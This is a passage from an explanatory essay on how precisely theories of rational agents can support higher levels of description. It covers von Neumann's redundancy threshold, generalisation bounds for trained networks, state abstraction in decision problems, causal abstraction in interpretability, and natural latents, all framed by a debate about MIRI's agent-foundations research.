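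Filan's main reply was that a theory can come with error bars, or stated limits on how wrong it may be, so that people working on the next level can allow for its failures. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the designers of the higher levels allowed for a certain number of bad logic gates. He thought a model of a market might still hold with some irrational traders for the same reason, provided their mistakes were uncorrelated. The figure of 0.60 assumes that one failure ruins everything, which good design can prevent.

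A majority vote is the simplest such design. Three parts do the same job, and the system accepts whatever answer at least two of them give. If each part fails with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong only when two or three fail at once:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Ten levels built this way all hold with probability 0.93 instead of 0.60.

### Von Neumann's threshold

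This calculation assumes that the part that counts the votes never makes a mistake. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that he published in 1956, dropped the assumption. Let ε be the probability that the voter malfunctions and η the probability that each of its three inputs is wrong. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is the sum above in a shorter form. The output is wrong if the voter works and the majority is wrong, or if the voter malfunctions and the majority is right. Its error rate is therefore

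ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

One can then build three copies of the whole arrangement, let another voter compare their outputs, and repeat. Starting with inputs that are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Voter's error rate | Error after one vote | Error after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 50% |

Voting can't bring the error below the voter's own error rate, and if the voter is as unreliable as the parts, voting slightly increases the error. In the first three rows, the error settles at a fixed value however many rounds follow. In the last row, it keeps growing until the output is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann showed that the threshold between these two outcomes is at ε = 1/6.

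A working machine has to meet a stricter condition because it computes as well as votes. When a component combines three different messages, an error in any one of them can make the result wrong, so the chance of error can roughly triple at each step before the next vote reduces it. Von Neumann's rigorous construction alternates computing with voting, and needs components that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. Keeping the chance of error in every output at 2 per cent requires components that fail at most 0.41 per cent of the time. He noted that more voting at each step would relax the 0.73 per cent limit, but not the limit of one sixth.

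This reliability requires a very large number of components. The construction roughly triples the number for every further step of calculation, so a calculation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them, which von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe. His second method, multiplexing, sends each message along a bundle of lines. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines are active and as "no" if at most 7 per cent are, and extra stages keep pushing the share of active lines back towards all or none. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. With components that fail once in 200 operations, each bundle would need about 14,000 lines. He thought this was impractical with the technology of the time, but a quarter more lines would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable.

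Both methods work less well if errors are correlated. Suppose each of the three parts still fails 5 per cent of the time, but 1 percentage point of that comes from a shared cause, such as a power cut, that stops all three at once. The majority then fails about 1.5 per cent of the time, twice as often as before, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 1 per cent. If every failure has a shared cause, the vote achieves nothing. Von Neumann saw this danger in networks with feedback, where a mistake can return to the component that made it and persist. He therefore wanted the lines in each bundle shuffled between stages. He also called it unrealistic to assume, as he had, that each component's error rate is constant whatever its past inputs.

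This is a serious problem for Filan's analogy. Transistors usually fail independently of one another, and manufacturers can test millions of them to measure how often they fail. A theory that makes a false assumption about agents is wrong in the same direction every time someone applies it. For example, if it leaves out the effort of thinking, it will overestimate how carefully every clerk in a firm decides, and hiring more clerks won't cancel the error. Error bars can still help with a consistent error if they are wide enough to include it and narrow enough to be useful, but they have to be estimated by some means other than redundancy.

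### Governments, firms and auctions

Filan also doubted that people need a precise theory to build something worthwhile, and gave liberalism as an example. The founders of the United States argued at length about how a state could secure individual liberty and then designed a government. He considered the result imperfect but very successful, and thought that countries in the same tradition were over-represented among wealthy ones. Shah wouldn't have made the political claim himself but found it plausible, and agreed that developing theories like liberalism was worth the effort. He counted the American government as one level above the theory of liberalism.

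It isn't clear that he counted the levels correctly. One could call the constitution the first level, the legislature and courts that work under it the second, and the agencies that the legislature creates the third. Shah gave no rule for counting, so his opponents can't easily show that a given case has two levels. The constitution's framers also planned for error by dividing power among three branches that could restrain one another, because they expected officials to abuse it. This is somewhat like von Neumann's redundancy and has the same weakness, since the restraints can fail together if one faction controls all three branches. The example is poor evidence, though, because Filan chose his countries knowing how they had turned out.

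He had better evidence for his other example, management. He said that people learn rough theories of how to run a company and that companies that apply them do better, and he linked to a study of management advice in developing countries. A field experiment in India fits his description. It gave 20 textile firms, each with about 300 employees, a diagnosis of their management and then four months of free advice from a large consulting firm (Bloom 2011). The full study, *Does Management Matter?*, compared randomly chosen plants that received the advice with control plants. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, because quality and efficiency improved and inventories shrank, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. The working-paper version reports a gain of 11 per cent.

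Because the plants were chosen at random, the experiment is good evidence that the advice caused the gain. But the theories behind the advice don't predict a gain of 11 or 17 per cent, so the researchers had to measure it. This supports Shah's view of what imprecise theories are good for. The consultants applied their ideas directly to a factory, where the owners could see whether inventories shrank and drop whatever didn't work. Someone who used the same ideas to design a national economy, without trying them on a factory first, would not have had that check.

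Auction design is a harder case for Shah, because economists have based auctions directly on the idealised rational agent. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a radio licence is worth £100 to a bidder. Bidding £120 instead of £100 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between £100 and £120, and then she wins and pays too much. Bidding £80 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between £80 and £100, and then she loses a licence she could have bought at a profit. So she should bid exactly £100, whatever she believes about the others. If all the bidders reason this way, the licence goes to whoever values it most.

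That is a precise prediction about a group, derived from a precise theory of its members. New Zealand sold radio licences in auctions of this kind around 1990, and one firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6, the next-highest bid. The reasoning about how to bid was still correct, but it doesn't determine how many serious rivals will turn up, and the government's revenue depended on that. Auction theory counts somewhat against Shah's third claim, since it is a theory about rational agents that is precise enough to build on. However, an auction's designer writes the rules and decides which bids are possible, and nobody can restrict an AI system's options in the open world so tightly.

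### A few likely assumptions

Demski offered a different way to reach high confidence, taken from computer security. A security expert wants an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely by itself. If three independent assumptions each hold with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability of about 0.97, however complicated the system is. The expert doesn't usually need an exact model of the attackers, and a system that relied on one would probably be less secure.

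Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. If that system is a level or more above an imprecise theory, it is hard to state the right assumptions and nearly impossible to be very confident in them.

The history of encryption supports both Demski and Shah. A cryptographer can argue that a message is safe if the attacker doesn't have the key and can't solve a certain mathematical problem. As Demski said, this requires no theory of what attackers want or how they think. But attackers have recovered keys by measuring how long a computer takes to decrypt messages, because the time depended on the key. The argument relied on the unstated assumption that attackers could observe only the machine's output, which was false of the machines people had built. Engineers could fix this by making every decryption take the same time, because they understood each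 step of the computation. Someone who found a false assumption about a trained neural network often couldn't make such a repair, so Shah's answer is stronger for machine learning than for software written by hand.

Shah had less need for such arguments because he expected researchers to fix problems as they came up. In the 2019 interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he told AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, that he had more faith in this approach and less faith than MIRI in crisp formalisations of intelligence and in proofs that an AI system is safe. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in smaller ways before any could cause human extinction, and he thought people would learn from those failures.

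This is error correction over time, and it too works only if the early failures resemble the later ones and come soon enough for people to respond. Shah guessed that if a system went from below human level to far above it within a week, the chance of doom would be about 70 per cent or more, though he barely endorsed the number. Someone who expects such a jump has more reason to want a theory that works the first time, even if researchers are unlikely to produce one. So Shah and MIRI disagreed about the value of theory partly because they disagreed about the speed of progress in AI.

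### Error bounds for trained networks

Filan's reply depends on theories that come with error bars. Shah said he would be surprised if mathematical theories of embedded rationality, which concern agents that are part of the world they reason about, ever came with tight error bars. He compared them to deep learning theory, which as far as he knew gave no tight bounds on how well a trained neural network would do on new data, except in special cases that didn't include the field's main successes.

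Researchers call such a limit a generalisation bound. It is an error bound on the difference between a model's performance on the examples used in training and its average performance on new examples from the same source. One common kind depends on how briefly someone can describe what the model has learned. Leaving out some small terms, it has the form

accuracy on new examples ≥ accuracy on training examples − √(*C* ln 2 / 2*m*)

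where *C* is the length of the description in bits, *m* is the number of training examples, and the inequality holds with high probability. There are at most 2*ᶜ* descriptions of length *C*. If *C* is small, there are few candidates, and it is unlikely that any of them did well on a large number of examples by luck.

Suppose a model has trained on 450,000 problems and someone can describe what it learned in 7,000 bits. The formula then subtracts about 7 percentage points, so a model that solves 60 per cent of the training problems should solve at least 53 per cent of new ones. If the description instead has to list four billion parameters at 16 bits each, the formula subtracts about 22,000 percentage points. The guarantee is then vacuous, because every possible model has an accuracy above minus 22,000 per cent.

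This is why bounds for large models have been hard to obtain. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls the problem notoriously difficult, and gives bounds for the choice of a prompt (the text that instructs a model) rather than the choice of the model's billions of parameters. Other researchers compress the model first. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the resulting bounds apply to the compressed model and may not hold for the original. For instance, one well-known result about the language model LLaMA 2 is for versions that store each parameter in two bits.

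Even a bound that isn't vacuous can be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives one for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. It measures error in bits per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each additional bit halves the probability the model gives the correct next token. Random guessing scores 15.62 bits, or about one chance in 50,000. The measured error is 7.37 bits, or about one in 165. The bound guarantees only that the error is below 14.84 bits, or about one in 29,000, which is barely better than random guessing.

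Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) report the tightest of these recent results in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They studied a common method of training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. They started with a four-billion-parameter model and trained a "teacher" version without trying to make what it learned compressible. Then they trained a "student" to imitate the teacher while changing very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. What the student learned was on average 14,796 times more compressible than what the teacher learned, yet the student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance.

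Zhu and colleagues did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using about 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems in each. The accuracy they could guarantee was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's measured accuracy and within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's. When they left out the teacher and trained the small set of numbers directly, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 per cent lower on average.

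These results make part of what Shah said out of date. A bound within about ten points is narrow enough to be useful for some purposes, and it covers a kind of training central to recent progress. But it applies to the student, not the teacher, and Zhu and colleagues say nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed enough without losing performance. The bound also assumes that the problems users give the model come from the same distribution as the training problems.

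That last assumption matters most for building further levels. Someone with 10,000 fresh problems with known answers can use a simple statistical formula, without any theory of deep learning, to estimate the model's average accuracy on that kind of problem to within about 1.2 points, with 95 per cent confidence. But engineers at the next level need a limit on how wrong the model can be when the problems change, and neither the test nor the bound provides one.

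An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors occur together. Three copies of one network, given the same question under the same settings, will tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them won't reach the error rate of 0.00725 in the earlier example. Three networks that different companies trained on much the same text may share many mistakes too. To apply von Neumann's method, engineers would have to measure how often the models fail together.

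### From MIRI's theories to safer AI

Shah's second claim was that MIRI's plan had too many steps between theory and safe AI. As he understood the plan, MIRI's researchers would develop a theory, other AI researchers would use it to change how they do machine learning, and the changed methods would produce safe AI. He admitted that these were steps of inference rather than layers of abstraction, but thought the same principle applied.

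Filan counted the levels both above and below a theory. If a theory of decisions is based on logical induction, MIRI's work on limited reasoners, it is one level above logical induction, and a theory of how several such agents behave together is two levels above. Below logical induction, engineers would have to approximate the reasoner with a machine-learning algorithm, which runs on numerical software, which runs on hardware. Filan thought MIRI's papers had more levels below them than above, and that most of the lower ones were unproblematic. He thought machine learning was the exception, because so little theory explained it. Shah replied that machine learning was the only level he was worried about, so by this point their disagreement was quite narrow.

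How much precision the plan needs depends on what the theory is for. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for the research, which they call highly reliable agent designs:

- *Incidental utility*: the work produces some useful knowledge, for example about how flawed decision procedures could make an AI system fail.
- *Deconfusion*: researchers can't make advanced AI safe while they are so confused about what agents, beliefs and counterfactuals are.
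- *Precise specification*: a theory could let people build at least one advanced AI system from the ground up.
- *Prediction*: a theory could tell people roughly how any AI system will behave, however its makers built it.

Precise specification and prediction follow Demski's distinction between building an agent and predicting what it will do. Both require a precise theory, so Shah's third claim applies most directly to them. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though John Wentworth, who works outside MIRI, does. Daniel Dewey, of the funder Open Philanthropy, accepted less of the plan than Shah did. He thought even a precise theory might take too many resources to apply to a practical system, and cited AIXI as work that hadn't been applicable to real systems.

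Deconfusion can succeed without producing a precise theory. MIRI's researchers compared their position to planning a trip to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus, when the first job would be to learn how to think about the problem. Yudkowsky expected that whatever people could eventually use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, and that the complicated parts of the theory wouldn't carry over. If he was right, a theory could be useful several levels up even though most of its details didn't carry over. *Something like realism about rationality* accordingly guesses that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, would reject Shah's first claim, while Demski would reject the third. It compares the help MIRI hoped to give with that of Bayesian probability, which helps people justify machine learning methods even though few of them calculate exact Bayesian answers.

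The comparison shows that an idealised theory can influence engineering without supporting a series of exact predictions that build on one another. But that influence falls far short of guaranteeing safety. Someone who understands Bayesian probability can see why a method ought to work, but still has to train the network and test it. Shah also objected to deconfusion, arguing that an imprecise theory was too many steps away from a real system to help. That objection is less convincing than his argument about building, because a rough idea can help people avoid a mistake. An engineer who knows only that errors can be correlated will avoid putting all three backup pumps on one power supply.

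MIRI later gave the research a lower priority. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought research on making AI systems safe was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Four years earlier, Shah and Demski had both been pessimistic about whether there would be enough time. Because MIRI's reason was a lack of time, its decision is little evidence about whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on.

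## When a coarser description keeps its predictions

A coarser description can keep its predictive power, as temperature shows. In several simpler settings, mathematicians have found exact conditions under which coarse descriptions work. In some of these, they have also proved how much someone can lose by using a coarse description when the conditions only nearly hold.

### Merging the states of a Markov chain

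A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Someone who sorts the states into groups can treat each group as a single state if the chain is lumpable, which means that, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same total probability of moving into the second. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell described this condition.

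Suppose a Markov chain has states A, B and C, and that B and C each move to A with probability 0.3. If B and C are merged, the merged state also moves to A with probability 0.3, regardless of how often the system moves between B and C or which of them it enters from A. The two-state chain therefore predicts when the system will be in A exactly as well as the three-state chain does. It loses only the distinction between B and C.

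Now suppose that B moves to A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.4. If *q* is the probability that a system in the merged state is really in B, its chance of moving to A is

0.2*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*)

and the merged description leaves *q* out. Imagine that 500 people start in B and 500 in C, that everyone who doesn't move to A stays put, and that nobody returns from A. At the first step about 100 people leave B and 200 leave C. An observer who can't tell B from C would estimate that 30 per cent leave at each step, and would expect about 28 people to remain after ten steps. The true average is about 57, nearly all of them in B, because C empties faster.

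The observer could avoid this mistake by claiming only that between 20 and 40 per cent leave at each step. That forecast stays accurate but becomes much less precise, allowing for 600 to 800 people after one step and 6 to 107 after ten. An economist who describes all the clerks in a firm as one typical clerk runs the same risk. The description may fit the firm's past well and then fail because the mix of clerks has changed.

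### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Lumpability is a strict condition, so we might expect few complicated systems to satisfy anything like it. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for exact coarse descriptions of 256 simple systems, some of which behave in very complicated ways.

Each system is a row of black and white cells that all change at once. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each of them, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a rule for the coarse cells that gave the same result in two cases:

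- running the original rule for *N* steps and then coarse-graining
- coarse-graining first and then running the coarse rule for one step

They required the two results to match exactly, whatever colours the cells had at the start.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic. A black cell is a car, a white cell is empty road, and at each step a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the road into pairs of cells and recorded only how many cars each pair contained. Over two steps, exactly one car moves from a pair to the next if the pair contains a car and the next pair isn't full. This is true wherever the cars are within their pairs, so even in traffic jams the coarse model predicts exactly how many cars each pair contains.

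Rule 146 is more surprising, because its patterns look random and a small change at the start can spread without limit. A white cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were. Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. A block is therefore black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks are black now. This coarse rule is easy to follow by eye, but it describes only how large black regions shrink, not the irregular pattern around them.

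Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus their variants with left and right, black and white, or both exchanged. They suspected that larger blocks would work for these rules but that they had run out of computing power. They conjectured that almost every cellular automaton has an exact coarse description if the blocks are large enough. They reasoned that the rule for a large block isn't arbitrary, because a short program can generate it by running the original rule. In support, they found that about a third of the 256 rules coarse-grain to two colours with blocks of just two cells. The success rate for randomly chosen four-colour rules was about one in 16 million.

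The figure of 240 overstates how much useful simplification they found. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. With blocks of six cells, its coarse description merges the 64 possible patterns into 63. With blocks of twelve, merging reduces the number of patterns by 28 per cent. Rule 110 also has a much simpler coarse description. One pattern of five cells can never arise once the rule has started running. If a block counts as black only when it has that pattern, every coarse cell is white after one step and stays white. This prediction is exact but has little use.

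People can stack exact coarse descriptions without limit because, unlike approximate ones, they introduce no errors that could accumulate. If rule B describes rule A in blocks of two and rule C describes rule B in blocks of three, then C describes A in blocks of six or fewer. For example, rule 105 coarse-grains to rule 150, which coarse-grains to itself, so rule 105 has exact descriptions at ever larger scales.

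### Decisions made with merged states

Real systems rarely satisfy such conditions exactly. Israeli and Goldenfeld said that approximate versions were hard to find for cellular automata, because the problem has no small quantity by which to measure the error. Decision problems do have such a quantity, which is how much worse an agent does when it uses the coarse description.

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with choices. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ, so a reward ten steps away is worth 35 per cent as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.9, and 90 per cent as much if γ is 0.99. The largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

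An agent that merges several states has to choose the same action in all of them. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on what this can cost. The value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward from taking that action and choosing optimally ever after. Suppose the agent merges states only when the value of every action differs between them by at most ε. It then finds the best policy for the simplified problem and uses it in the original one. Whatever state it starts in, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

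2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof first shows that the values in the simplified problem are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The agent may therefore overrate the action it chooses by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so its choice can be up to 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best. It can make such a mistake at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2ε/(1 − γ)².

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only if ε is less than (1 − γ)/2. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum at γ = 0.99, the agent must know that the values differ by less than 0.0005 on a scale that runs to 100. An agent that cares about the distant future can therefore rely on this guarantee only if its coarse description is extremely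 accurate.

Knowing the values of all the actions also amounts to having solved the problem, and Abel and colleagues did solve each problem first in their experiments. A more practical method is to merge states that have similar rewards and similar probabilities of moving into each group, which is an approximate form of lumpability. Their bound for this method is much weaker:

2ε(1 + γ(*n* − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

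where *n* is the number of states in the original problem. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of about 1,800 out of 10. To bring it down to 2, the rewards and probabilities would have to agree to within about 0.00001.

These limits are for the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. Abel and colleagues tested the method based on action values in five small problems, with γ = 0.95, which limits the total reward to 20. In one, a taxi has to collect passengers and take them to their destinations. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without any loss, although the bound allows a loss of 16 to 20. Above 0.025, performance fell sharply because, Abel and colleagues explained, the taxi earns no reward once the merged description omits something it needs to reach its goal. In a problem with 100 randomly connected states and many nearly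 optimal policies, performance declined gradually instead. The loss therefore depended on the kind of problem as well as on ε.

The proof can also cover a second round of merging, in which the agent groups the states of the simplified problem. Call the tolerances of the two rounds ε₁ and ε₂, with ε₂ measured on the values in the simplified problem. By the same reasoning as before, the second round makes each choice at most 2ε₂/(1 − γ) worse within the simplified problem. Translating that choice back to the original adds at most 2ε₁/(1 − γ). The total loss is at most

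2(ε₁ + ε₂) / (1 − γ)²

So the bounds add. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01 per round, the loss is at most 4 out of 10 after two rounds and 8 after four, and after five there is no guarantee left. Here too there is no sharp line between one level and two. But the result supports Shah's demand for tight bounds, because the number of levels an engineer can add depends on how small each ε is.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

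A coarse model can predict an undisturbed system well and still be useless for working out what would happen if someone changed it. Suppose one kind of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, another lowers it, and a doctor records only the total. If the two kinds usually occur in the same proportions, the total may predict risk quite well. But the doctor can't say what lowering the total by 10 per cent would do, because the effect depends on which kind a treatment reduces.

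The theory of causal abstraction gives a condition for a coarse model to be reliable in this way. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, called a translation between two causal models exact if intervening and then coarse-graining always gives the same result as coarse-graining and then intervening. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the condition is

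τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here *L*ᵢ is the detailed model after an intervention *i*, and "Run" means computing the value of every variable in a model. τ translates detailed states into coarse ones, and ω translates *i* into an intervention on the coarse model, *H*. In the cholesterol example, no suitable ω exists for treatments that change the proportions, because two treatments with the same effect on the total can have different effects on the heart.

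Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern criticised this definition in 2019 and proposed a series of stricter ones. In a constructive abstraction, as they define it, each coarse variable depends on a separate group of detailed variables, and the coarse model must give the right result for every intervention on its variables.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small neural network that receives four numbers, each 0 or 1. The coarse model of the network is a circuit that checks whether the first two numbers are equal and whether the last two are equal, then outputs whether the two checks gave the same answer. In the network, a pair of units performs the first check. One unit is active when the first number is larger than the second, and the other when it is smaller, so the two units have equal activity exactly when the numbers are equal.

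To test the circuit as a description of the network, a researcher can give the network the input 1, 1, 0, 1. The first two numbers match and the last two don't, so the circuit's answer is no. The researcher then replaces the activity of the pair of units with the activity it has when the first two numbers are 1 and 0. In the circuit, this changes the first check from "equal" to "unequal". Both checks now give the same answer, so the output should change to yes. If the network's output matches the circuit's for this and every other such replacement, the researcher can predict the effects of tampering with the network from the circuit alone.

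Most networks don't match a simple circuit perfectly, so researchers need an approximate version. They can measure the distance between the two sides of the equation and report its average or maximum over all the interventions. Researchers who study neural networks usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of these replacements for which the network gives the output the coarse model predicts. With two equally common outputs, guessing scores about 50 per cent. The accuracy is an average over the replacements someone chose to try, so a score of 95 per cent doesn't bound the error for other interventions.

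### Mappings that make any model fit

Rubenstein and colleagues gave no criterion for choosing among exact translations and left the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its complexity to later work. This omission matters a great deal in the study of neural networks, where the activity that corresponds to a coarse variable is usually spread over many units. Researchers look for this activity by training an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activity into new variables. They then intervene on the new variables and translate the result back into the layer's original variables.

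Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem needs a few more assumptions, which they consider reasonable:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
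- Every layer can take on some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

Because a layer's activity identifies the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated map can itself perform the computation credited to the network. It can work out what the algorithm would do with that input and rearrange the activity so that the network gives the same output.

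Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm worked out the order of the names, then chose one. With a complicated alignment map, its interchange-intervention accuracy was close to 100 per cent even for untrained models with random parameters. The map also fitted the algorithm to smaller trained models that couldn't do the task. They measured this accuracy on examples they had not used to train the map, so an ordinary check for overfitting would have missed the problem.

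The same problem affects the rational-agent model. If a researcher may use any mapping from brain activity or company records to probabilities and utilities, she can describe almost anything as maximising expected utility. This is like choosing a person's utilities to fit whatever he has already done, except that here she chooses the mapping between levels.

Philosophers met this difficulty long before large neural networks existed. Geiger and colleagues recount that early theories of computation counted a physical system as running a program if some mapping existed between the states of the two. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too weak, and David Chalmers responded by requiring the parts of the system to have the same causal relations as the parts of the program. Geiger and colleagues accept that loose limits on the mapping can produce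 too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that the most productive way to study the question is through generalisation and prediction. On this view, a mapping should be judged by how well it predicts what the network will do in cases beyond those used to find it.

This reply fits a limitation that Sutter and colleagues pointed out. Their theorem proves that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data, and they call the map in the proof a form of extreme overfitting. In one of their experiments, even a complicated map scored only about 50 per cent for an algorithm that copied its first input, apparently because the map wasn't powerful enough. But their results on random models also show that the new cases have to be quite different from the old ones, and that changing the names in sentences of the same kind is not a hard enough test.

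Another reply is to allow only simple maps. As the largest language model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough, and a linear map came close to a perfect score only after training was complete. So we do seem to learn something about the network from how simple a working map can be. But it is hard to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read information out of a network's activity, and never settled it. Allowing only linear maps also excludes information that a network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks store information this way.

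Even linear maps can cause problems. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They imagine adding a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing later in the model. Suppose the unit's activity, *g*, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Suppose also that the model writes "is" when another quantity, *n*, is negative and "are" when it is positive, and that *n* is −0.5 for both words.

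Suppose a researcher's map has one variable for *g* + *n* and another for *g* − *n*. For "man" these are −1.5 and −0.5, and for "woman" the sum is 0.5. If she replaces the sum for "man" with the sum for "woman" and leaves the difference alone, *g* becomes 0, *n* becomes 0.5, and the model writes "are". Because the map links two unrelated quantities, she could wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's sex to choose the verb.

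Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in real models, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a coarse description must match the network under intervention to be faithful, but that a match is not enough to show that it is. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against a coarse model, but a high score is much weaker evidence for it.

### Concepts that different observers share

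Another way to limit the choice of coarse variables is to prefer those that anyone else would also need. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a variable is guaranteed to meet this condition. They consider two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same observations. Each model explains the observations with latent variables, or latents, which nobody observes directly. For example, the bias of a coin is a latent that explains the results of many tosses.

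The theorem concerns two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and makes two assumptions. The first is that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of results. The second is that in each model the latent accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so someone who knew the latent could learn nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁. Wentworth and Lorell call this second assumption mediation.

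Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone is enough to work it out. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium. A physicist could measure it very precisely in either portion and, knowing it, would learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion by examining those in the other.

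If Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob chooses determines it. *X*₁ and *X*₂ both contain the information in Alice's latent, and in Bob's model they can share information only through his latent, so his latent must contain it too. Bob could also use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since either satisfies mediation, so Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of his only if it is a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

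The result holds approximately when the conditions do. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε_med and redundancy by at most ε_red, someone who knows Bob's latent is uncertain about Alice's by at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. Mediation holds exactly, because the tosses are independent once the bias is known, and redundancy fails by about 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines which side came up more often to within about 0.12 bits.

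The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, but moving to a coarser description can improve it. Someone who treats 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observations gets a poor bound on how well another person's latent determines the die's bias. Treating them as two batches of 500 probably gives a much better bound, since each batch is enough to estimate the bias well.

Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value whichever observation it is calculated from, and the observations are otherwise unrelated. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree about the probabilities and about how to divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂. Bob's latent determines Alice's, but the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function from his to hers may be. Computing that function might be as hard as computing one of the elaborate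 alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues used.

The theorem still gives a clearer test of whether an agent's utilities are more like permittivity or like a moth's fitness. Suppose an economist explains a woman's choices of insurance and investments by a single attitude to risk. That attitude is a natural latent if he could estimate it from either set of choices alone, and if it accounts for everything the two sets have in common. Any other model, even one written in terms of neurons, must then contain her attitude to risk in some form if it makes the same predictions and accounts for the connection between the two sets. But if he would conclude from her insurance that she is very cautious and from her investments that she isn't, redundancy fails. Someone else could then predict her choices just as well with a model from which nobody could recover a single attitude to risk.

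## Describing the same decision in more or less detail

The umbrella model has two states, rain and no rain, and gives a value of 0 to being caught in the rain without an umbrella. But a drizzle is easier to bear than a storm, and getting wet matters more on the way to a wedding than on the way home. Someone could divide "rain" into as many cases as she liked and calculate the expected utilities again. If the recommended choice changed each time, it would depend on how many cases she happened to use.

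### Savage's small worlds

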